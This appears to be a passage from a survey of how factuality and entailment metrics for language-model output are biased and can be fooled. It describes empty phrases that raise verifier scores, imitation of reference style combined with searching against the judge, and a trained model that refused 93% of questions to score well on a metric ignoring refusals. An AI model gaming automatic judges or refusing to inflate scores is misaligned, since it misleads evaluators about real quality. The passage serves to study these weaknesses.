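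The count of misjudged pairs can make a verifier look worse or better than it is. If the difference between two systems has a p-value of 0.04 under the labels and 0.06 under the verifier's decisions, the pair counts as misjudged, although the scores may be almost identical. But even a large change in the systems' relative scores does not count as a reversal if the labels cannot establish which system is better. For example, on ExpertQA, people found errors in 16.7% of Bing Chat's claims and 20.3% of those from a GPT-4 system with document retrieval, while GPT-4 Turbo's decisions gave error rates of 34.1% and 9.8%.

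Seo and colleagues found that ExpertQA's labels are among the least reliable in the collection. Human labels are just another verifier's decisions. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), GPT-4o and people who labelled from scratch chose the same label, out of three, in only 56% of cases. An independent person who judged a sample of the disagreements agreed more with GPT-4o than with the original assessor.

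A verifier's ranking of systems is more reliable when the differences between their true error rates are large compared with how much its bias varies from system to system. On TofuEval-MediaSum, the six systems' true error rates all lie between 18.6% and 20.4%, but GPT-4 Turbo underestimated some by 6.6 points and others by up to 12.9, so the order of its scores is close to meaningless. On LFQA, a set of long answers, its bias varied even more, by about 15 points. But the true error rates range from 7% to 79%, and GPT-4 Turbo put only one of the 15 pairs of systems in the wrong order.

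A verifier whose bias differs between systems can also exaggerate a real difference between them. On the web questions in RAGTruth, people found errors in 0.6% of GPT-4's claims and 3.6% of Llama 2 70B's. Bespoke-MiniCheck rejected 4.3% and 26.2%, so a 3-point gap became a 22-point gap. If the verifier's error rates had been the same for both systems, the measured gap would have been smaller than 3 points.

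### Copied errors and supported paraphrases

The bias is probably uneven partly because verifiers tend to accept copied errors and reject supported paraphrases. To measure this tendency, Godbole and Jia sorted the claims into five groups by the share of each claim's two-word sequences that also occur in the document. On summaries and long answers, the verifiers caught only about half of the unsupported claims in the group with the highest overlap. A sentence copied from the source with one wrong name or number often passed. All five verifiers also rejected supported claims more often when overlap was low.

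The verifiers may be relying on shared words, or these claims may be harder to judge. An unsupported claim that copies most of its wording from the source usually contains a small error that anyone could miss, and a supported claim with little overlap may require an inference. Separating these explanations would require rewording the same claims without changing their meaning. The scores favour systems that copy, whichever explanation is right.

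### Splitting long documents

Some verifiers can read only a few hundred words at a time, so a metric that uses them has to cut long documents into chunks. In the experiment with Bespoke-MiniCheck, chunking made the verifier accept fewer supported and fewer unsupported claims on average, but the size of the effect varied widely across datasets. It was largest on WiCE, where, for documents of more than 500 words, acceptance of supported claims fell from 84% to 63%, while rejection of unsupported claims rose only from 87% to 91%.

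Godbole and Jia also worked out which claims chunking was most likely to affect. They took the share of a claim's word pairs found in the whole document and subtracted the highest share found in any single chunk. A positive result means no chunk contains all the matching pairs. For such claims, chunking changed the verdict from supported to unsupported more than 10% of the time on 8 of 11 datasets, while the opposite change always happened less than 5% of the time.

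### Repairing the scores

Godbole and Jia tried three ways to correct Bespoke-MiniCheck's error rates on RAGTruth. Each used human labels for one of six systems and tested the correction on the other five. The verifier gives each claim a score between 0 and 1 and normally accepts it above 0.5, and two of the methods moved this threshold. One chose the threshold at which the verifier rejected the same share of claims as people did, which makes the bias on the labelled system zero. The other chose the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy. The third method was adjusted counts, which corrects the reported rate using the verifier's two acceptance rates. The table gives the average size of the remaining error, in points, over all choices of labelled system:

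| RAGTruth subset | No repair | Threshold for zero bias | Threshold for balanced accuracy | Adjusted counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 1.9 | 14.8 | 15.3 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 2.3 | 10.2 | 10.5 |
| Web questions | 14.4 | 3.4 | 20.2 | 7.2 |
| Texts from Yelp data | 15.4 | 6.0 | 19.3 | 26.9 |

Tuning for zero bias helped on all four subsets. It finds the point where false acceptances and false rejections cancel, without making the verifier more accurate. These errors seem to have roughly cancelled for the other systems too.

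Tuning for balanced accuracy made the estimates worse on every subset, because balanced accuracy gives the few unsupported claims as much total weight as the many supported ones. Suppose 5% of claims are unsupported, and a new threshold catches 10 percentage points more of these but wrongly rejects 5 points more of the supported ones. Balanced accuracy rises by 2.5 points, but the reported error rate rises by more than 5 points, nearly all of it from false rejections.

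Adjusted counts helped only on the web questions. The worst results came when the labelled system was GPT-3.5 Turbo, the best system on most subsets. On the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, this raised the average error from 4.5 points to 65.6, because GPT-3.5 Turbo made so few unsupported claims. When any of the four open models was the labelled system, adjusted counts did improve on the raw scores for these summaries, leaving an average error of 1.8 to 2.4 points. Godbole and Jia assessed the repairs only by the size of the remaining errors, and did not test whether the corrected scores ranked the systems better.

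### Rankings that survive a change of method

Some evidence also suggests that a metric can change a great deal without disrupting the ranking. VeriScore takes about 100 seconds per answer because it extracts, looks up and checks claims in separate steps. *VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to extract and check all of an answer's claims in one pass, making the evaluation 6.6 times faster. It scored 12 language models on 100 prompts (the paper names only 11), and the models' average scores correlated at 0.94 with those from VeriScore.

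VeriFastScore and VeriScore agreed less on single answers and individual claims than on model averages. Their scores for single answers had a correlation of 0.80, and VeriFastScore reproduced both the claim and the verdict for only 66% of VeriScore's claims. Averaging a model's scores evidently cancels out many of these differences.

The 0.94 is still weak evidence that verifiers are interchangeable. VeriFastScore was trained on VeriScore's verdicts, so the two are not independent and may well share mistakes. Both scores also depend on how many claims an answer contains, and two programs can produce the same count even if their verdicts on support differ. A high Pearson correlation also doesn't guarantee the same ranking. The models in this test fall into a high-scoring commercial group and a low-scoring open one, which raises the correlation regardless of the order within each group. In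 Godbole and Jia's results, Bespoke-MiniCheck had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the human labels on RAGTruth's web questions but still put 4 of 15 pairs in the wrong order.

Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, provide a better test, because their verifiers did not learn from the metric they were replacing. They had four open models check the claims in FActScore's human-labelled biographies:

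| Who checked the claims | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI | Gap between lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 | 29.0 |
| Gemma | 48.8 | 60.0 | 67.3 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 62.5 | 17.2 |
| Olmo | 67.1 | 78.4 | 82.4 | 15.3 |
| Qwen | 42.8 | 49.7 | 52.6 | 9.8 |

All four verifiers kept the systems in the same order but shrank the gap by 36% to 66%. The order was easy to keep because neighbouring systems were at least 13 points apart.

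Lage and Ostermann then replaced both the extractor and the verifier and scored ten other sets of biographies. The new scores correlated with the original ones at over 0.99 and ranked the models in the same order as FActScore's ChatGPT-based version, even though GPT-4's score dropped from 73.1 to 50.1. Min and colleagues had published two sets of scores for these ten models, using the same extractor but different verifiers, and the order at the top differed between them. GPT-4 led ChatGPT by 1.5 points in one set and trailed it by 0.5 in the other.

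Agreement between two automatic judges is also weaker evidence than agreement with people. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five recent models choose the better of two chatbot answers in 4,000 comparisons that already had human votes. Kendall's tau between a judge's ranking of nine systems and the human ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. Two judges from different companies agreed on all 23 pairs of systems with a clear human preference, including one pair that both got wrong. Which answer is better is a much vaguer question than whether a source supports a claim, so verifiers will probably agree better than these judges did, but they could share mistakes too.

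### Retesting published gains

Developers often use a factuality metric to show that a new training method works, and typical gains are only a few points. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce five such methods, including FactAlign by Huang and Chen. None of the published results held up in full:

| Method | Result | Published | Repeated |
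|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Gain over standard training, biographies | 5.6 points | 2.6 points |
| FactAlign | Change in F1 after retraining | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
| KnowRL | Accuracy on attempted short questions | 1.9% to 4.6% | 2.0% to 5.7% |
| FactGRPO | Gain in precision, biographies | 21.2 points | 1.1 points |
| FAITH | Average gain in precision | 1.2 points | 0.3 points |

The table is a little unfair to some methods. Amatya and colleagues gave FactGRPO about a tenth of its published training and retrained FactAlign without one of its data sources. Huang and Chen's released FactAlign model did beat its starting point, by 2.7 points. The table is too favorable to KnowRL. Its gain reproduced, but the metric leaves out refusals, and the trained model refused 93% of the questions. It answered two of 500 correctly, compared with nine before training.

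Amatya and colleagues then applied all five methods to the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, and scored long answers with VeriScore. No method clearly improved on the untrained model. After they removed irrelevant claims, two results were significantly better. FAITH had higher precision on biographies, but only because its answers had shrunk to a few words, and FactGRPO's combined score rose by 0.017. They trained each method once, with small budgets, so full training could still produce larger gains.

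Choices in the evaluation changed the scores by more than any method did:

- **Judge.** Replacing GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b changed up to a third of the labels on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions. FAITH and FactGRPO stayed far behind the untrained model. But FactAlign and FLAME, which had been 1.1 points apart, changed places.
- **Evidence.** Checking biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web results lowered the untrained model's precision from 35% to 14%. FLAME and FactGRPO went from slightly below the untrained model to above it.
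- **Target number of facts.** The untrained model's combined score on biographies was 0.442 with $K = 5$ and 0.331 with $K = 29$. The order of the methods didn't change, but raising $K$ from 20 to 23 was enough to make FactGRPO's small gain insignificant.
- **Relevance.** Removing supported claims that did not address the prompt lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for methods that wrote long answers. One biography of a garden designer had earned credit for facts about garden designers in general.

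Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. If these rates applied to the untrained model's biographies, its true precision would be about 57% instead of 35%. This estimate is rough because the sample was not random and leaves out claims the two disagreed on. Still, a possible error of 22 points is much larger than the differences between methods that produce long outputs.

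### From precision to recall

Nearly all of these results concern precision. Godbole and Jia, Lage and Ostermann, and Amatya and colleagues test whether evidence supports an answer's claims. VeriScore and VeriFastScore use recall at $K$, so their agreement is not evidence about how well answers cover reference facts.

The formulas for precision also apply to recall, but the errors may differ in size and even in direction. Most claims in a precision test are supported, whereas many answers cover less than half of the reference facts. With its error rates from TofuEval-MediaSum, MiniCheck-RoBERTa would report a precision of 67% when the true figure is 80%, but a recall of 49% for an answer that covers 30% of the reference facts. The same verifier can therefore underestimate precision and overestimate recall. The real overestimate of recall would probably be smaller, because a reference fact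 that an answer never mentions is easier to reject than a subtle error in a summary.

The penalty for paraphrasing could be worse for recall. Summaries often reuse their source's wording, but the answer and the reference usually have different writers, so more true matches will share few words. Document splitting matters less when the verifier can process the whole answer, but a metric that compares single statements has in effect split the answer into very small chunks.

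*ARE-bench* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, includes the recent test closest to a recall check. Models judge whether an agent's work meets each item on a checklist. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Flash agreed on 93% of 9,874 verdicts. Rankings of seven agents also stayed similar, with average rank correlations of 0.95 and 0.90 between judges on the benchmark's two summary scores. But Qwen passed 37% of the items that DeepSeek failed. There are no human labels to show which judge was right, so a developer would need to check either judge's list of failures by hand before using it to decide what to fix.

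## Tests built to make entailment scoring fail

Researchers have also written edits and whole answers designed to make these metrics give a misleading score. Some make the verifier misjudge a single pair, which a more accurate verifier would fix. Others produce a misleading total even when every verdict is correct, because the metric ignores the order of the facts or how much each one matters.

### Edits that should not change the score

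Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six metrics that compare a summary with its source. Five were specialized systems, including a MiniCheck model and the NLI-based SummaC, and the sixth was a prompt for GPT-4o mini. The test used summaries in which people had found a factual error and corrected it with a minimal edit. GPT-4 also rewrote the summaries in ways that should not have changed the facts, such as paraphrasing or simplifying them. A good metric should score the corrected summaries higher and the rewritten ones about the same as before.

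Only the prompted model did both consistently. The score from QuestEval, a metric that generates and answers questions, hardly changed after the corrections, and some of the other metrics changed more after a harmless edit than after a correction. MiniCheck's score also tended to drop after rewordings that used negation, such as changing "The author mistakenly believed their ACT test was on a certain day" to say that the author did not realize the test was not on that day.

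Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, ran a similar test on long documents. GPT-4o made seven kinds of edit to 711 human-written summaries of stories, court judgments and computer science papers. The table gives average scores for the court judgments and four of the edits:

| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | Shortened | Negations added | Source sentence added |
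|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck 7B | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

Paraphrasing lowered AlignScore by 0.14 and SummaC-Conv by 0.12, but barely changed MiniCheck. This fits the link Godbole and Jia observed between word overlap and errors. Harder claims cannot explain the drop, because the paraphrases keep the same content and change only the wording.

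Scores drop most for negation, which Mujahid and colleagues treat as a weakness of the metrics, but the negation edits probably changed the facts. In their printed example, the edit changes a sentence saying that certain neural networks learn from observations of fluids to say that they do not. An NLI classifier labeled 56% of the negated sentences about court judgments as contradicting the original summary, compared with at most 3% for any other edit. If those sentences are false, MiniCheck's score should have fallen from 0.84 to about 0.37. It fell to 0.40, so MiniCheck may have been mostly right, and AlignScore, which fell much less, may have missed many of the new errors. The classifier could have misread some negations, though, and nobody checked the edits by hand.

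The higher scores after adding a source sentence can also be explained by averaging. These summaries average 4.2 sentences, so one more fully supported sentence would by itself raise SummaC-ZS from 0.38 to 0.50. The measured score was 0.48. Ramprasad and Wallace saw similar increases and object that the summary still contains its original error. This is a fair objection to averaging, but it does not show that the verifier misjudged any sentence.

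Context had a larger effect than most of the edits. The scores in the table are from runs where MiniCheck received the whole document. When it received only retrieved source sentences, its average score for the same unedited summaries was 0.47, and adding two neighbouring sentences on each side raised this to 0.60.

### Phrases with no content

Ramprasad and Wallace then looked for text that raises scores without adding facts. They collected the word pairs most typical of high-scoring summaries and found phrases such as "the document discusses". Four of the six metrics scored that phrase alone more than 0.2 higher than real summaries. Appending it, or a sentence claiming the summary agrees with the document, raised scores by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a real error. The increase was often larger than the score difference between summaries from large and small language models.

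In one of the most extreme examples, adding the fragment raised MiniCheck's score for the claim that water has "structural memory" from 0.005 to 0.49, so the claim would still fail at the usual threshold of 0.5. In an AlignScore example, the score rose from 0.33 to 0.76, which would turn a rejection into an acceptance. Metrics that first extract claims should have some protection, because an extractor like VeriScore's would probably discard the fragment as unverifiable.

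These results suggest that the trained metrics rely partly on surface features. To test this more directly, Ramprasad and Wallace trained a small classifier on only those features. All six metrics did worst on the summaries that this classifier confidently got wrong. However, that group is also likely to include summaries with wrong human labels, which would lower every metric's score there.

The prompted model resisted the empty phrases, but it sometimes relied on what it had learned in training instead of the source. When the source had been altered to support a false claim, the model wrongly preferred a true but unsupported claim in 3.1% of cases. With unaltered sources, it preferred the unsupported claim in only 0.2%. Such errors matter most for fiction, recent changes and disputed facts, where the source may differ from that training.

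### Accusations, plans and shared words

A verifier can also go wrong when a text mentions something without asserting it. It might treat an accusation as a fact, or a planned event as one that has happened. It might also accept a malformed statement because its words match those in the text.

An answer that resembles a reference fact without entailing it could wrongly raise recall if the verifier accepts it. If the reference fact is "The director copied the script", an answer saying that a former colleague accused the director of copying it does not entail the fact. Likewise, "The studio plans to release the film in May" does not entail "The studio released the film", and neither does "The film released the studio", even though it contains the same words. A similarity filter will pass all of these pairs to the verifier, which has to reject them.

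The extraction step can cause the same error. De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, had language models turn sentences into short statements, nesting one inside another where necessary. For example, "Jordan heard Bob was looking for her" contains the statement that Bob was looking for Jordan, which may be false. In early trials, models were only about 65% accurate at deciding whether the text presented a statement as a fact, so the final method does not accept nested statements on their own. A factuality metric could follow this rule by keeping "accused" or "heard" in the extracted fact, because without them even a perfect verifier will check the wrong claim.

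But rejecting everything implicit would be too strict. Mistral Large 2 drew explicit and inferred statements from 15 short descriptions of social situations, then rejected 22.5% of them. People rejected only 7.0%. On another 15 sentences, shorter and more factual, the difference was not statistically significant. People were asked whether a statement was *deducible*, which is looser than entailment, so some of the model's rejections could be right for a recall metric.

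### Imitating the reference's style

Galat and Rizoiu's program for CheckThat! 2026 builds an article by copying the first usable sentence from each web page and adding the link. It puts "According to" and the website's name before each copied sentence, to imitate human fact-checkers, and places one template sentence at the start of the article and another at the end. Galat and Rizoiu conclude that text in the reference's style gets a higher entailment score "regardless of factual content alignment".

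Their measurements support a weaker claim. On 3,372 validation articles, the "According to" phrase raised the entailment score by 0.010 and each of the two citation scores by 0.035. The competition's overall score, an average of four parts, rose by 0.020, and entailment accounts for only about an eighth of that increase. They did not test articles with false content in the same style, which they would need to do to show that content doesn't matter.

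Still, even a small increase is suspicious, because the added words should make entailment harder in both directions unless the human article cites the same website. "According to a website, the bridge closed" doesn't strictly entail that the bridge closed, and the bridge closing doesn't entail that the website reported it. Layout had a larger effect than wording: adding one more template sentence to the introduction lowered the entailment score by 0.032, probably in part because it moved later sentences into different three-sentence chunks.

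An increase of 0.010 can matter when choosing between systems. The second and third highest entailment scores in the competition were 0.012 apart, and this template-based entry had the second highest. The overall winner scored 0.278 on entailment, below the organisers' baseline of 0.298, so selecting on entailment alone would have ruled it out.

Training on such a score is riskier, because the model can learn whatever phrases raise it. Galat and Rizoiu came close to doing this when they ran the competition's citation judge, Llama 3.2 1B, inside their own program. If the judge rejected a copied sentence, the program tried the next one. This mostly served to avoid false rejections, since a page should always support a sentence copied from it. Without the search or the added phrase, the judge accepted only about a third of the copied sentences on the test set, although citation parsing may have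 caused some of the failures.

The same search over machine-written sentences would find false acceptances just as easily. If a verifier accepts each false sentence with a 10% chance, independently of the others, a program that tries five has a 41% chance of finding one that passes. The false acceptance rate measured on ordinary answers would then be far lower than the rate on answers selected this way. A developer who trains or selects on an entailment score therefore needs a different verifier for the final evaluation, and human labels for some of the optimized system's outputs.

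### True statements in a misleading order

A false story can consist entirely of true statements. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces *MontageLie*, a benchmark of such stories based on 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books. GPT-4o mini split each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and GPT-4o mini wrote a new story with the events in that order.

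A three-event example shows the problem:

1. Mara reported a safety fault at her factory.
2. The factory fired her.
3. She spoke to a newspaper.

Suppose an answer says that Mara reported the fault, then spoke to a newspaper, and then lost her job. This order suggests that the factory fired her for talking to the press, which cannot be true because she spoke to the newspaper only after losing her job. But the source supports each event, so precision is 3/3. If the three events are the reference facts, recall is also 3/3. Even a perfect verifier would give these scores, because it is asked only whether each event happened, not in what order.

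Zheng and colleagues used the *AUC-ROC* to measure how well each method separates true summaries from false stories. The AUC-ROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true summary scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 50%. In the easiest stories, 80 to 90% of event pairs are in the wrong order, compared with only 5 to 15% in the hardest.

| Method | Easiest | Hardest | Average of four levels |
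|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore with GPT-4o mini | 50.9% | 49.7% | 50.5% |
| AlignScore | 56.5% | 56.3% | 56.6% |
| Single prompt, Qwen 3 32B | 65.8% | 59.2% | 63.5% |
| Single prompt, GPT-4o mini | 68.8% | 58.6% | 64.2% |
| DoveScore with GPT-4o mini | 69.1% | 57.9% | 65.3% |

Every existing method averaged below 65%, and FActScore did no better than guessing. The single prompts did somewhat better because the model was given the whole story. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well detect more of the changes, but that would not help FActScore, because it checks each fact separately.

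*DoveScore*, which Zheng and colleagues propose as a remedy, separates events from descriptions that do not depend on time. It checks each statement against the source, then has a language model put the supported events in order, once according to the source and once according to the answer. With $S_E$ and $S_D$ for the shares of events and descriptions that the source supports, $S_O$ for the share of event pairs in the right order, and $\alpha$ for the share of all statements that are events,

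$$\text{DoveScore} = \alpha\, S_E\, S_O + (1-\alpha)\, S_D$$

In the example about Mara, one of the three pairs is in the wrong order, so the score is $1 \times 1 \times 2/3 = 0.67$. If the answer also contains three correct descriptions of the factory, the score rises to 0.83, although the story is just as misleading. The penalty also shrinks as stories get longer. Ten events form 45 pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events lowers the score by only about 0.02, even if the swap reverses cause and effect.

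DoveScore was 8.6 percentage points better than the best earlier method that checks pieces of text separately, but only 1.0 point better than a single prompt with the same model. On the hardest stories, the single prompt did slightly better. DoveScore's main advantage over the single prompt is therefore that its parts show whether a low score comes from false facts or from their order. Another possible repair is to extract the implied cause as a claim, such as "The factory fired Mara because she spoke to a newspaper". An ordinary verifier could then reject the claim, but the extractor would have to detect a cause that the text only suggests.

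### When minor details hide a vital omission

Recall can also be misleading if every reference fact counts equally. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question about how many planets the solar system has. An answer can describe all the planets and get nearly full marks without giving the number.

The *VITAL* metrics use GPT-4o to label claims and reference facts by importance, then score only the vital ones. VITAL recall is the share of vital reference facts that the answer supports, much like AutoNuggetizer's main score. VITAL precision is the share of the answer's vital claims that the evidence supports. Two stricter versions flag the whole answer if any vital claim lacks support or any vital reference fact is missing.

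To test these metrics, Wanner and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions, then remove or falsify the most important information in each answer. The table gives the results for questions with a single correct answer:

| Measure | Original | Key information missing | Key information wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore precision | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| VITAL precision | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
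| Recall, equal weights | 27.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| VITAL recall | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |
| Answers flagged for an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |
| Answers flagged for a missing vital fact | 54.3% | 68.1% | 68.5% |

VITAL precision and recall respond much more strongly to the changes. The flags are less useful because they also catch about half of the original answers. Some of those answers may contain real errors, but other flags are probably false alarms. For open-ended questions, the omission flag caught 87.2% of the original answers and 91.2% of the answers with missing information, so it barely distinguishes the two groups.

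The edited answers are also imperfect. In one, the opening sentence assigns Geronimo to the Sioux but still describes his band as Apache, so a verifier can find support for the correct tribe in an answer that is supposed to be wrong. Labelling importance takes one extra model call per answer. The full evaluation, including the older metrics, took 450 GPU-hours for about 20,000 answers, or roughly 80 GPU-seconds each.

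Jafari and colleagues keep all the facts but give them different weights. A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. With equal emphasis on the two ratings, the weight of fact $k$ and the weighted recall are

$$w_k = \frac{\text{relevance}_k - 1}{4} + \frac{\text{salience}_k - 1}{4}, \qquad R_w = \frac{\sum_{\text{covered } k} w_k}{\sum_{\text{all } k} w_k}$$

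The six models tested covered a larger share of the highest-ranked facts than of the full list. This may be partly because the rater was a language model, which could give high ratings to the facts that language models usually mention. Weighting the facts adds little work, but the metric still requires a coverage decision for each of the 7 to 11 reference facts that an average prompt has.

These methods can give very different scores. Suppose the reference for a biography of Mary I contains one vital fact, how she came to the throne, and nine minor details. An answer covers only the nine details. Equal weighting gives a recall of 0.90. If the vital fact has two ratings of 5 and each detail has two ratings of 2, the weights are 2 and 0.5, and the weighted recall is $4.5/6.5 = 0.69$. VITAL recall is 0. Weighting reduces the effect of minor details, but enough of them can still produce a high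 score despite the omission. Wanner and colleagues say that the source of suitable weights is an open question, and suggest that the weights may depend on the type of question and on users' preferences.

### Lists, order and contradictions in GAMUT

*GAMUT*, the 2026 benchmark behind the thresholds for lists of dishes, accounts for both importance and order. Chen and colleagues wrote reference checklists for 1,813 questions about photographs, mostly taken with smart glasses. Each part of a checklist starts as a single fact, a list in which every item is required, a list in which only some items are needed, a process with ordered steps, or a relationship. Fixed rules turn these parts into separate checks, about 15 per question. A process becomes one check for each step and at least one more for the order of the required steps.

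For each check, a language model decides whether the answer meets it, partly meets it, omits the information or contradicts it. With $m$, $p$, $o$ and $x$ for the number of checks with each verdict, the score for one level of importance is

$$T = \frac{m + 0.5p - 2x}{m + p + o + 2x}$$

The final score weights critical content at 0.6, valuable content at 0.3 and context at 0.1. If a level has no checks, its weight goes to the other levels. If the remaining weights keep their proportions, the biography of Mary I scores about 0.14, with the vital fact counted as critical and the details as context.

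Penalizing contradictions can change a ranking. Claude Opus 4.8 met 45.3% of the checks and contradicted 2.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro met 52.1% and contradicted 5.9%. If all checks are pooled and contradictions are treated as omissions, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads by about 6 points, but the penalty puts Claude 2 points ahead. Claude's published score is also higher, at 53.1% against 51.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score of the 14 models, at 58.7%, and it failed far more checks by omitting the required information (29.2%) than by contradicting it (4.1%).

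Most of the effort goes into writing the checklists. Gemini 3.1 Pro researched and drafted them, then audited its own drafts and searched again for missing evidence. Chen and colleagues did not expect a general pool of annotators to improve the drafts, so a small in-house team revised them in two rounds. Scoring all 14 models takes about 386,000 verdicts. Since Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the first drafts, the checklists may favour facts that Gemini models tend to mention. When the questions named their subjects and needed no photograph, Gemini models got three of the four highest scores.

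### The verifier inside each repair

These repairs all still need correct verdicts on individual facts. If a verifier's acceptance rates, $s$ and $f$, do not depend on importance, the error formula for ordinary recall also holds for weighted recall, with the true weighted coverage replacing $c$. Weighting changes what the metric measures but does not correct the bias. The lenient verifier from the earlier examples, with $f = 0.28$, would still give credit for 28% of missing vital facts.

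A wrong verdict on an important fact also distorts results more than before. In an average GAMUT checklist, changing one critical check from omitted to met raises the score by about 10 points, compared with 3 points for a context check and under 7 if all checks counted equally. Flagging an answer for any unsupported vital claim is especially sensitive to verifier errors. If a verifier has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each supported claim, it will flag 19% of fully correct answers with four vital claims and 43% of those with eleven. Four and eleven are roughly the average numbers of vital claims for single-answer and open-ended questions, respectively, in the tests by Wanner and colleagues, so verifier errors could explain many of the flags on unedited answers.

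DoveScore relies on GPT-4o mini to split the text, check the facts and order the events. The ordering may be the weakest step. In the study of implicit information, GPT-4o mini agreed with the majority of people on only a third of questions about which event came first, often because it found no clear relation where people saw one. Those questions were about short sentences, so the figure may not hold for long stories.

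For GAMUT, the judge's choice between "omits" and "contradicts" can matter more than the rest of the formula. Suppose the three events in Mara's story are all critical, and the answer passes the three content checks but fails the order check. The score is $(3-2)/(3+2) = 0.20$ if the judge labels that failure "contradicts" and $3/4 = 0.75$ if it labels it "omits".

Chen and colleagues compared three judges on all 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the models identically, with scores at most 2 points apart. Qwen3-VL 235B gave scores 4 to 11 points higher than Gemini did. Chen and colleagues conclude that no judge favours its own answers, but Qwen's largest increase, 11 points, was for itself, which moved it ahead of GPT-4o. Its second largest was for the smaller Qwen3-VL 8B, which moved up two places. This could be a preference for its own family or a tendency to miss the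 kinds of errors that Qwen models make. Human verdicts on a sample of the checks would help distinguish these explanations and show whether Gemini and Claude agree because both are right.
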